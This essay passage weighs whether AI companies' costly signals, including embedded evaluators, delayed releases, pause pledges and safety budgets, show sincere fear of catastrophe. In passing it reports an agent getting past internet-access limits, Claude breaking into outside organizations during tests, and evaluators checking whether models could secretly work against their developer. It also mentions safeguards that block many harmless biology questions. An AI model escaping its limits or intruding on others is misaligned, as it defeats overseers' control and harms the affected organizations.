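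METR's study is a preview of how that might go, although Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says it is separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress, and interviews with researchers, and left METR free to reach its own conclusions. Anthropic then removed a good deal from the published report, including the analysis of what might limit further acceleration. McCandlish said the missing parts were commercially sensitive and could have helped others go faster. Both someone who fears a race and someone who merely wants to win it would have reason to keep such details secret.

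OpenAI has published more specific terms. Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Depending on the assessment, it may show them material including source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of its models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the tasks and limits.

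| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may remove confidential details from reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run only at first; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; may not publish results on internal-only models |
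| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

These are serious investigations, and OpenAI may not remove a finding from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable. But the evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to staff and that none can read Slack, where employees talk to one another (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and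 that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says that outside auditors were still negotiating small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. The terms do little to address Tomek Korbak's worry that his former colleagues are afraid to speak to outsiders, since the staff with the most to say may not be on the approved list.

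None of the four assignments covers how OpenAI divides its compute or whether it keeps its own safety commitments. If managers again refused chips to a team like Superalignment, an evaluator might hear about it only from an approved employee. Apollo could not publish the employee's account unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo established the facts independently, though it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

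## Which costs are hardest to fake?

Evaluators with good access could confirm that a company spends what it claims on safety, but they could not confirm that its leaders believe in the danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given up sales, delayed training, quarrelled with the government and backed laws that bind them, and executives sometimes cite such acts as proof of good faith. Four questions help decide which of these acts are good evidence:

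- Can outsiders observe it?
- Does it cost a pretender more than a believer, once gains are counted?
- Is it hard to reverse?
- Does belief in the danger explain it better than self-interest does?

Good answers to three of these questions can't make up for a bad answer to the fourth. A $10 billion data centre is easy to see, expensive and hard to undo, but an executive who thought extinction risk was nonsense would build it too.

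Outsiders need to be able to check what a company did, but an act is better evidence if the company didn't expect anyone to be watching at the time. Early safety hires are an example.

### The delay of the first Claude

The best-known attempt to read AI companies' behaviour this way is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It mainly examines how governments can judge one another's intentions, but one of its three case studies covers the release of language models. Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper was published.

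"Decoding Intentions" defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will hurt the sender if they back down. This definition fits promises well, but it omits Spence's condition that a signal must cost more to fake than to send sincerely. The paper also counts investment in more interpretable AI models as a reducible cost, meaning one that can be offset over time. But if better products earned some of that money back, a company that doubted the danger would recover it too.

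The case study compared OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and how the company had tested it. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought the rush set off by ChatGPT had drowned out this message. Anthropic had held Claude back until another company released something similar, and the researchers read the lost revenue as an installment cost that made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible.

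The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had reprimanded Toner because the paper seemed to criticize OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's, and had told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended it as an academic paper. She and three other directors had voted to dismiss him on 17 November, a few days before the report, and she left the board when he returned. The quarrel suggests that Altman cared a lot about OpenAI looking careful, which makes the company's displays of caution weaker evidence that its executives believe their warnings. It doesn't show what anyone thought about the risk of extinction.

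Anthropic has said that it trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Amodei later said that waiting had a clear business cost because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But what matters is the cost he expected at the time. Almost nobody foresaw how popular chatbots would be, including people at OpenAI. If Anthropic's leaders had thought there was a 5% chance that an early launch would be worth $20 billion, and otherwise almost nothing, they were giving up $1 billion in expectation. (The figures are invented.)

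The best self-interested explanation for the delay is that a young company with few staff and little computing power wasn't ready to serve millions of people. Outsiders couldn't see the decision when Anthropic made it, which makes it stronger evidence because there was no audience to impress. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* notes that not all signals are intentional. The delay is moderately good evidence that Anthropic's leaders worried about a race in 2022, though outsiders have to rely heavily on the company's own account.

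### Restricting Mythos

According to Amodei's account in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In between, only a small group of partners could use them, for cyber defence. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts the number of partners at about forty companies. It adds that an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

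Nobody has published the cost of the delay. Amodei says that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". At Anthropic's average rate for the first nine months of 2026, four months of revenue is about $14.8 billion. If the delay reduced that by 5%, which is only a guess, it cost $740 million, about four times the estimated yearly pay of the company's 119 safety staff. By October Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so four months was perhaps half the time in which Mythos had no close rival at that task.

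Self-interest explains much of the delay. Anthropic said that Mythos could find thousands of unpatched holes in every major operating system and browser. If criminals had used it to empty bank accounts, the victims would have sued, and the government would probably have intervened. Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve everyone. Withholding a model also attracts attention, which Anthropic's leaders knew because Jack Clark had made the public case for holding back GPT-2 when he worked at OpenAI.

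The delay produced safeguards as well as publicity. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post that its writer describes as "low-confidence shower thoughts", says that the public model released in June was Mythos with added safeguards.

 The four months therefore went at least partly into work on safety.

The restriction is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believed Mythos could do serious damage through hacking. It is weaker evidence that they fear extinction, because a company that feared only lawsuits and angry banks would have had similar reasons to wait.

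### Pausing after an accident

OpenAI's restraint in 2026 followed public accidents. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got past limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

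OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra eight days later. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns voiced by OpenAI's researchers. Shelving a model is better evidence than pausing training, because customers can see that a model has not arrived, whereas they learn about a training pause only from the company, which can use the chips for something else. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the extra revenue a better model would have brought in.

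OpenAI hasn't said what any of this cost. By then it needed to reassure customers and placate legislators, and another attack could have brought much harsher restrictions, so a company whose leaders dismissed the risk of extinction would probably have paused too.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. In a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Outsiders don't know when the run would otherwise have started, so if a shipment of chips had arrived late, the company could have described that delay as caution. It could also use the chips it already had to serve paying customers in the meantime. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban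 superintelligent AI, responded that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

If embedded evaluators confirmed the original start date and the reason for changing it, Anthropic's delay would be considerably stronger evidence than OpenAI's pauses, because no single accident forced it. But Anthropic could still easily reverse the delay by starting the run at any time.

### The conflict with the Pentagon

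In October 2025 Amodei wrote that there were "products we will not build and risks we will not take", even for money. Four months later the Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, tested this by demanding the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

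Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic until a Friday to comply. TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’* reported that Amodei said the company could not do so "in good conscience". The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump accused the company of putting American lives in danger.

The contract was small for Anthropic, but the designation could have cost far more if it had forced every military supplier to drop Claude. Amodei later said that it legally affected only customers' use of Claude directly under the department's contracts, according to daily.dev's *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The cost may therefore have been smaller than Anthropic's leaders expected, whereas with the first Claude it was probably larger. The expected cost is the one that matters for judging what they were willing to give up.

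Publicity may have been a welcome result of Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon without being its aim. A sceptic could say the stand pleased staff and made the company look principled to customers, but Amodei's conduct only partly supports this. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the company had wanted a deal since the beginning, and it offered to keep supplying its models during any transition.

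The larger problem is that the refusal is strong evidence that Amodei will accept losses for a principle, but little evidence about whether he fears extinction. Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn't the Hero We Need* points out that the dispute was about contract wording, and that Amodei doesn't oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle. He has written that they "have legitimate uses in defending democracy" but are not yet reliable enough. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, he says that today's systems would endanger soldiers and civilians. Someone could hold that view, and hate mass surveillance, without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

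### Supporting a law

Anthropic was the only major AI company to openly back California's SB 53, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. Anyone could observe the endorsement, and Anthropic could not undo that endorsement once the bill became law. The main cost was political. Sacks accused the company of regulatory capture soon afterwards, and Amodei felt he needed to publish a long statement emphasizing his agreement with the administration.

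The regulatory capture explanation fits SB 53 poorly. Amodei said the bill was written to affect only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it did not burden the startups that Sacks said he was protecting. A better self-interested explanation is that the law required little new work from Anthropic, which already published a safety plan and tested its models, and made its rivals do the same.

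The charge is stronger against the wider rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block dangerous models, with penalties linked to worldwide revenue. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps out generic medicines. Small startups would again be exempt, but a large company that gives away its models, such as Meta, could suffer badly if a government could block their release.

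In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) draws on long experience with corporate claims to conclude that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". His judgment is some evidence, because he has met many executives who were faking. But a good pretender would make the same impression, so the political damage to Anthropic is stronger evidence.

### Giving away shares

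In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledges cost nothing to make and are not binding. If a founder's shares were worth $10 billion, keeping the pledge would cost $8 billion, far more than any safety payroll.

A pledge that founders honor would also be ambiguous evidence. People who have never thought about AI risk give fortunes to hospitals and universities, so generosity alone doesn't show that a donor fears extinction. Honoring the pledge does weaken the charge that founders are frightening people to get rich, because a founder who will keep a fifth of his shares personally gains only a fifth as much when alarm raises the price. Even so, a 1% rise in the share price would make the founder in this example $20 million richer, and he might enjoy deciding who gets the shares he gives away.

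Anthropic also contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to thezvi. If that means 5% of the whole company, it was worth roughly $75 billion at the IPO price. A completed transfer is much harder to reverse than a pledge. The transfer's value as evidence depends on what the fund pays for and whether anyone independent of the company controls it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the industry's best-known attempt to restrict itself. The company published it in September 2023 and promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The embarrassment of breaking that promise was supposed to make it credible.

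Suppose a pause would cost a company $3 billion in lost sales, and its leaders, if they believe in the danger, value the added safety at $1 billion. The table uses these invented figures to show what they would do at different penalties for breaking the promise.

| Cost of breaking the promise | A believer, whose net cost of pausing is $2bn | A pretender, whose net cost of pausing is $3bn |
|---|---|---|
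| $0.5bn | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| $2.5bn | Pauses | Breaks it |
| $3.5bn | Pauses | Pauses, but would hesitate to make the promise |

At the lowest penalty, the promise is not good evidence of belief, because a pretender could make it and then break it with little consequence. A believer would break it too, so a broken promise is no evidence of disbelief.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would leave the field to less careful ones, and Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility. This is a coherent position for someone who fears extinction. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023, and a promise to pause matters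 most when pausing would hurt the company. Tech Trenches' title, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, sums up the critics' reading.

Nine months later, investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The company may have lost some staff and goodwill, but any penalty seems far smaller than the cost of a long pause. Other companies can see this too, so a similar promise from any of them would now be less convincing.

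The new version of the scaling policy took effect in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but refused, at some risk, to drop two restrictions on military use. Critics who treat the policy change as proof of general insincerity have to explain that refusal, because a company that abandoned every principle under pressure would have dropped the restrictions too.

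California's SB 53 could have given the old promise some legal force, because it requires developers to follow the safety plans they publish. Instead, Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, complains that this framework is weaker than the scaling policy and contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally. Careful lawyers would advise any client to keep the two documents separate. But Anthropic still chose to be bolder in the document nobody could enforce, just as Amodei was bolder in his speeches than the company was in its prospectus.

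### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Calvin listed nine kinds of conduct that he thought clashed with Anthropic's warnings, one of which concerned the framework. Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions from the previous year that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He conceded some mistakes but argued that his list far outweighed Calvin's. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

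| Decision on Amodei's list | Can outsiders check it? | Can Anthropic reverse it? | Best self-interested explanation | Evidence that leaders fear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict biological safeguards | Yes, by asking Claude questions | Yes, at any time | Fear of lawsuits and regulators | Fairly strong |
| Delaying Mythos | Partly | No; the months are gone | Liability, publicity, too few chips | Moderate |
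| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Yes | Only by giving in later | Pleasing staff and customers | Weak, though strong on willingness to lose money |
| Backing SB 53 | Yes | No, once it became law | Imposing its own practices on rivals | Moderate |
| Refusing companies under Chinese control | Partly | Yes | Stopping rivals from copying Claude | Weak |
| Supporting limits on chip exports | Yes | Yes | Holding back Chinese competitors | Weak |
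| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Yes | Yes | Shaping future rules | Weak |
| Long reports on models and risks | Yes | Hard to withdraw once published | Legal duties and reputation | Weak to moderate |
| Giving stock to a public benefit fund | Partly | Hard, once transferred | Reputation and political goodwill | Weak |

The cost of Anthropic's biological safeguards is the hardest to fake, although they attracted less attention than Mythos or the Pentagon. They block so many requests that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says that rivals sometimes use this against Anthropic when competing for customers. The company loses a little business every day, and outsiders can check the refusals without its permission. Its rivals face similar lawsuits and largely the same laws, so legal risk explains only the strictness that all of them share. If Anthropic's filters really are stricter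 than everyone else's, fear of a man-made pandemic is a good explanation for the difference. Poor engineering is another possible explanation, since a badly built filter also blocks harmless questions.

Calvin's list needs the tests turned round. Here the question is whether a company whose leaders feared catastrophe would have been less likely to act this way. Four of his items concern growth:

- a team designing Anthropic's own chips
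- deals for $500 billion of computing power
- Claude's lead role in 26% of AI development work
- heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research

Amodei calls these commitments ordinary business and says they predate his call for a slower pace. At $179 million a year, $500 billion would pay Anthropic's 119 safety staff for about 2,800 years. But the commitments mostly show that Anthropic's leaders expect AI to be powerful and profitable, which they might expect whether or not they believe their risk warnings.

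Claude's role in building its successors is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the warnings. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that each new Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. In November Amodei wrote that he didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models fully autonomously. The two statements are consistent because people still supervise the work, but the company is moving towards the full autonomy that he considers unsafe.

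After the White House accord, Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Anthropic gave up nothing by saying this, and the remark restates a theory that Amodei has defended for years. He calls it a "race to the top", in which a responsible company at the frontier raises standards for everyone.

After Claude had broken into outside organizations during tests, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked this back. The letter is evidence against the view that Anthropic uses fear as advertising, since a company doing that would have been tempted to dwell on the danger. But it is also weak evidence against the company's sincerity, because someone who expects AI to escape human control should be slow to dismiss an early example. The company may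 have honestly thought that faulty test settings were to blame.

The strongest evidence is the draft bill that Anthropic gave to a few congressional offices, because the company did not expect the public to read it. The press published it in October. In June Anthropic had called for the government to be able to block dangerous models. The draft would let the Commerce Department do so only if it persuaded a federal court that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026). The risk would have to be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state rules on transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

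Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Charlie Bullock, whom he quotes, was less critical. He thought the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still limit emergency powers for fear that a president would abuse them. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made that fear plausible.

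Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company would revise the part about state laws. In his response, which Mowshowitz printed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also explained that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that left states free to regulate. So the draft may reflect what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. The draft is still the best evidence on Calvin's list that the company asks for less in private than it does in public. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

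Amodei chose decisions that make Anthropic look good and Calvin chose ones that don't, so an outsider can't settle the argument by comparing the lengths of their lists. The lengths mainly reflect how hard each man looked for examples.

### From cheap to hard to fake

The list below ranks typical examples of each allocation from easiest to hardest to fake. A narrow safety team hired in 2017, for example, would be harder to fake than one hired in 2026 to satisfy a law.

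| Rank | Allocation | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blog posts and speeches | Anyone can publish one, and an exaggerated warning rarely brings a penalty. |
| 2 | Job titles | Renaming a team costs almost nothing, and outsiders can't easily see what its members do. |
| 3 | Small grants | The money is real, but $10 million is about two hours of Anthropic's computing bill, and the publicity may be worth more. |
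| 4 | Broad headcount | The salaries are substantial, but any large software company needs security, moderation and legal staff. |
| 5 | Non-binding pledges of shares | Keeping one would be very expensive. Making one is free, and generous people who doubt the risk make them too. |
| 6 | Voluntary promises to pause | They address the right danger, but Anthropic withdrew its promise without an obvious penalty. |
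| 7 | Narrow headcount | Some of the work has little commercial use, but the payroll is small beside the company's income, and dismissals are easy. |
| 8 | Computing power for safety research | It costs more than salaries and takes chips from products. Only the company can see how it classifies the work, unless an auditor checks. |
| 9 | Veto power for a safety team | It can cost a company a launch. Leaders can overrule or close the team, so an unused veto proves little. |
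| 10 | Withheld products | Customers can see that the product is missing, and the lost sales never come back. Liability or a shortage of chips may explain the decision. |
| 11 | Enforceable commitments | An outsider can impose a penalty that leaders can't cancel. To separate believers from pretenders, it must be large enough to hurt and apply to catastrophic risk. |

No frontier developer has agreed to forfeit a sum close to the cost of a long pause if it breaks a safety commitment. A developer could, for example, place $10 billion with an independent trustee and lose it if the company trained a more powerful model before outside evaluators approved its safeguards. Leaders who expected to respect the condition would risk little by agreeing, while those who planned to ignore it would expect to lose the money.

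## Does a small safety team show that the warnings are insincere?

Critics of the AI companies also treat spending as evidence, but they ask why so little of it goes to safety. Olson wrote that the people making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in their jobs looked like a "rounding error" beside spending on making the systems more powerful. Axios observed that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed AI up. Only the charge of marketing implies that the warnings are insincere, because a hypocrite may believe them.

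The inference from low spending to disbelief runs like this:

1. Someone who gave catastrophe a 10% chance would spend far more than a few per cent of their resources on preventing it.
2. The executives spend only a few per cent.
3. So they don't really give catastrophe a 10% chance.

The available figures roughly support the second line. Outsiders estimate that safety staff make up 3 to 4% of the workforce, and Anthropic put safety's share of its AI R&D compute at 6%. The first line is much less certain, because how much a person should spend on preventing a danger depends on more than how likely they think it is.

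### How much would a believer spend?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to calculate it for a whole society. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derived this rule:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here *s* is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1% risk of extinction, the right-hand side is 0.018, so society should spend a little under 2% of its income. If the risk is 10%, society should spend about 15% at the same effectiveness, which seems to support the critics, but only 0.2% if the money is a hundred times less effective.

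In a fuller version, where each extra dollar achieves less than the last, Jones found that a 1% risk justified spending 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. He then ran the calculation ten million times with different assumptions, letting the risk vary between 0 and 2%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the best amount was still zero in 13% of the runs.

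An executive's refusal to spend more on safety can be good evidence that he is selfish but weak evidence that he disbelieves his warnings, because a selfish executive counts only his own life among those the spending might save. Suppose, with invented figures, that another $1 billion of safety work would lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. It would save about eight million lives on average, at $125 each, which is well worth the money to anyone who cares about other people. A founder who owns 2% of the company would bear $20 million of the cost. If he were selfish and valued his own life at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, the lower risk would be worth only $10,000 to him. He would have to value his life at $20 billion to break even.

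An executive may also be unusually willing to gamble. Jones (2025) estimated the largest one-time risk of human extinction that people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. The estimate was 33% under one standard assumption about how quickly extra money loses its value to people. For more cautious people it was 2% or less, rising to 25% if AI also halved death rates. "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" he added. Someone that tolerant of risk could sincerely expect a one-in-ten chance of disaster and build the technology anyway. But they should still want to reduce the risk when that is cheap, so risk tolerance explains the decision to build AI better than it explains a small safety budget.

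### Proposed shares

The best-known proposal for how much AI companies should spend on safety comes from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, and their colleagues. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), they asked large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that making models bigger would not by itself solve these problems, and that more research might make progress because people had done comparatively little. By the estimates they cited, only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They also thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

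These are reasons to spend much more, but not reasons to choose a third over a quarter or a half. The proposal also covers bias, reliability and defences against misuse, so its scope is closer to that of the broad staff count than the narrow one.

Hinton has suggested similar figures for computing power. In June 2024 he said that companies should use 20 to 30% of it to study how AI might escape human control, and that none was anywhere near that (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He told CBS News that the share should be "like a third". None of the companies in the CBS News report gave a number when asked how much they used. Anthropic published a figure of 6% in September 2026, which is less than a fifth of the share Hinton gave CBS News. OpenAI's leaders chose 20% in 2023, though only of the chips they had secured by then. Critics can fairly ask why they thought that much appropriate if they now think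 far less is enough.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a more detailed plan. Companies would have to spend about 5% of all their compute on safety research at first, and later perhaps 25%. A regulator would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, since most research probably mixes the two. The plan would therefore make companies publish nearly all the results and code from this research, so that a company that used the compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The initial 5% is also small enough that companies could spend all of it on capability without doing much harm.

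IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a trigger instead of a fixed share. Companies would move resources out of risky automated research, either into safety or into wider use of AI, once that research passed a danger threshold. An executive who agreed could spend little on safety today and still believe the warnings. But unless the company had written down the threshold in advance, it could keep saying that the threshold hadn't been reached.

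### Why might a sincere company spend so little?

A company may have a small safety team because it can't find enough qualified people. The September 2025 count found about 600 technical AI safety researchers worldwide, so a company that wanted a thousand could not have hired them. If this shortage is the main obstacle, companies should have many safety jobs they can't fill. Epoch AI's analysis of job openings gives little support for that explanation, since Anthropic was advertising more than twice as many jobs in sales and related work as in all kinds of research combined. Even a real shortage wouldn't excuse arbitrarily low spending on safety, because a company can pay for training, fund university research, or ask its own capability researchers to move to safety work. A shortage of people also wouldn't explain why the safety researchers a company already had were short of chips.

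Safety research may be limited mainly by chips, in which case more staff would only lengthen the queue for them. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Its safety research may use $1.2 billion of computing a year, an estimate that rests on the earlier guess that half its compute goes to R&D. That would be about $10 million a year for each of its 119 safety staff, several times their pay. A chip shortage would be a good reason to have a small team and a large computing budget, but it would not excuse having little of both, since the company decides who gets the chips. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, was short of compute because managers had refused its requests.

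Companies also say that safety is part of everyone's job. That claim could excuse any headcount, so it needs independent evidence. Outside evaluators could choose 100 engineers at random, review their work from last month, and estimate how much of it addressed catastrophic risk. They could also ask what happened when safety work threatened to delay other work. If the engineers spent nearly all their time on speed and sales, the company's claim would be false.

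Leaders may also doubt that more researchers would help. Jones's calculation implies that someone who thinks safety research is useless should spend nothing on it, however frightened they are. But they would then have a stronger reason to want AI development slowed or stopped, so we should expect them to press for that instead. The executives also don't talk as if they think the research is useless. Amodei wants to use the time gained by slower development to do more safety research, and OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in the hope that such research would work.

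Some doubts about whether extra safety staff would help concern the company more than the research. *Ten people on the inside*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical AI company that pays lip service to the danger but has ten employees who take it seriously. Its writer thinks those employees could substantially reduce the risk with cheap measures that don't inconvenience anyone. A reader, citing experience at Google, replied that almost every useful measure disrupts someone else's work. If the reader is right, ten more researchers would achieve little at such a company. But its leaders could fix that by making other teams cooperate, so they can't fairly use it as an excuse for not hiring more researchers.

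### Staying at the frontier

Amodei's own reason is that a responsible company has much more influence at the frontier. On this view, money spent on safety is dangerous if it lets a careless rival take the lead. Others in the industry also see a problem that no company can solve alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the chief executives were scared of what they were building and wanted something to "step in and defuse the race", but generally thought this impossible (openparliament.ca).

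Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is less sympathetic. Tom Reed quotes him as saying that the chief executives "only want to do the non-unilateral things". A sincere executive trapped in a race would say the same as an insincere one who wanted an excuse, since neither has to give anything up until everyone else does. It would be better evidence if a company accepted binding limits as soon as its rivals faced them too, or if rivals had demonstrably copied its safety practices because it was ahead.

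The race also can't excuse spending just any amount on safety, however small, because some safety work slows a developer very little. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. This developer would take 18 months to get from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts. If its compute doubles every six months and the speed of progress depends on the square root of the compute used for capability research, doubling safety's share to 10%, taken entirely from capability research, would delay that point by only about 18 days. Raising safety to a third of R&D compute, in line with Bengio and Hinton's proposal, would delay it by a little under two months.

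Amodei has described Anthropic's lead at one point as several months, so a company in that position could make the smaller change, and perhaps the larger one, without losing its lead. The delay might be longer if progress depends more heavily on compute. The developer could also avoid the delay by taking the chips from customers. In Gan's main example, doing so lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, and customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. If the chance starts at 25% instead, it falls to 14%. Those percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. An executive who accepted the assumptions and feared a catastrophe would find it hard to defend staying at 5%.

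A better argument for the critics is that companies neglect precautions that cost hardly anything. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a comparison with air traffic control. American controllers handle more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident a year, and the report on a single accident can run to nearly 200 pages. An AI company could investigate its own accidents that thoroughly without hiring hundreds of scarce researchers or giving up its lead. If it didn't, disbelief or carelessness would be a more likely explanation than a lack of resources.

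### Between sincere and insincere

An executive may believe in the danger and still accept a poor excuse for spending little because the excuse is profitable. This is motivated reasoning, and it is hard to detect because the person doing it is usually convinced. All the reasons above support what a company that wanted money would do anyway. That doesn't make them false, but it is worth checking whether an executive drops them when circumstances change. For example, a company that blames a shortage of researchers should expand its safety work once AI agents can do much of the research. If it gives a new reason to spend little instead, its reasoning is probably motivated.

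If the executive deceives himself only about what to do, his warning is still sincere. It is harder to classify an executive who sincerely puts the risk at 25% in an interview but plans the next year's budget as though it were 1%. Hinton told Fortune that short-term profits drive the owners of AI companies and that researchers are absorbed in small problems that interest them. Such people may believe the warnings but seldom think about them at work. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers a more calculating explanation, in which a researcher expects somebody to build dangerous AI anyway and decides to collect the salary and perhaps some power, but says this overstates the role of incentives.

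A company's spending can also be a compromise between leaders who disagree. Suppose the chief executive wants to give safety 20% of the compute, the head of research wants 3%, the head of finance wants 1%, and they settle on 4%. An outsider who took the 4% as a measure of the chief executive's fear would badly underestimate it. Readers of *Ten people on the inside* disagreed about how much compute the ten worried employees could get from a company whose leaders mostly ignored them, with guesses from 0.3% to 3%. The top of that range isn't far below the 6% that Anthropic reported, so a modest share might reflect the persistence of a few employees rather than the beliefs of anyone at the top. Knowing what each leader asked for, and whether the share changed when one of them left, would help show what individual leaders believe.

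### How far should the evidence move an observer?

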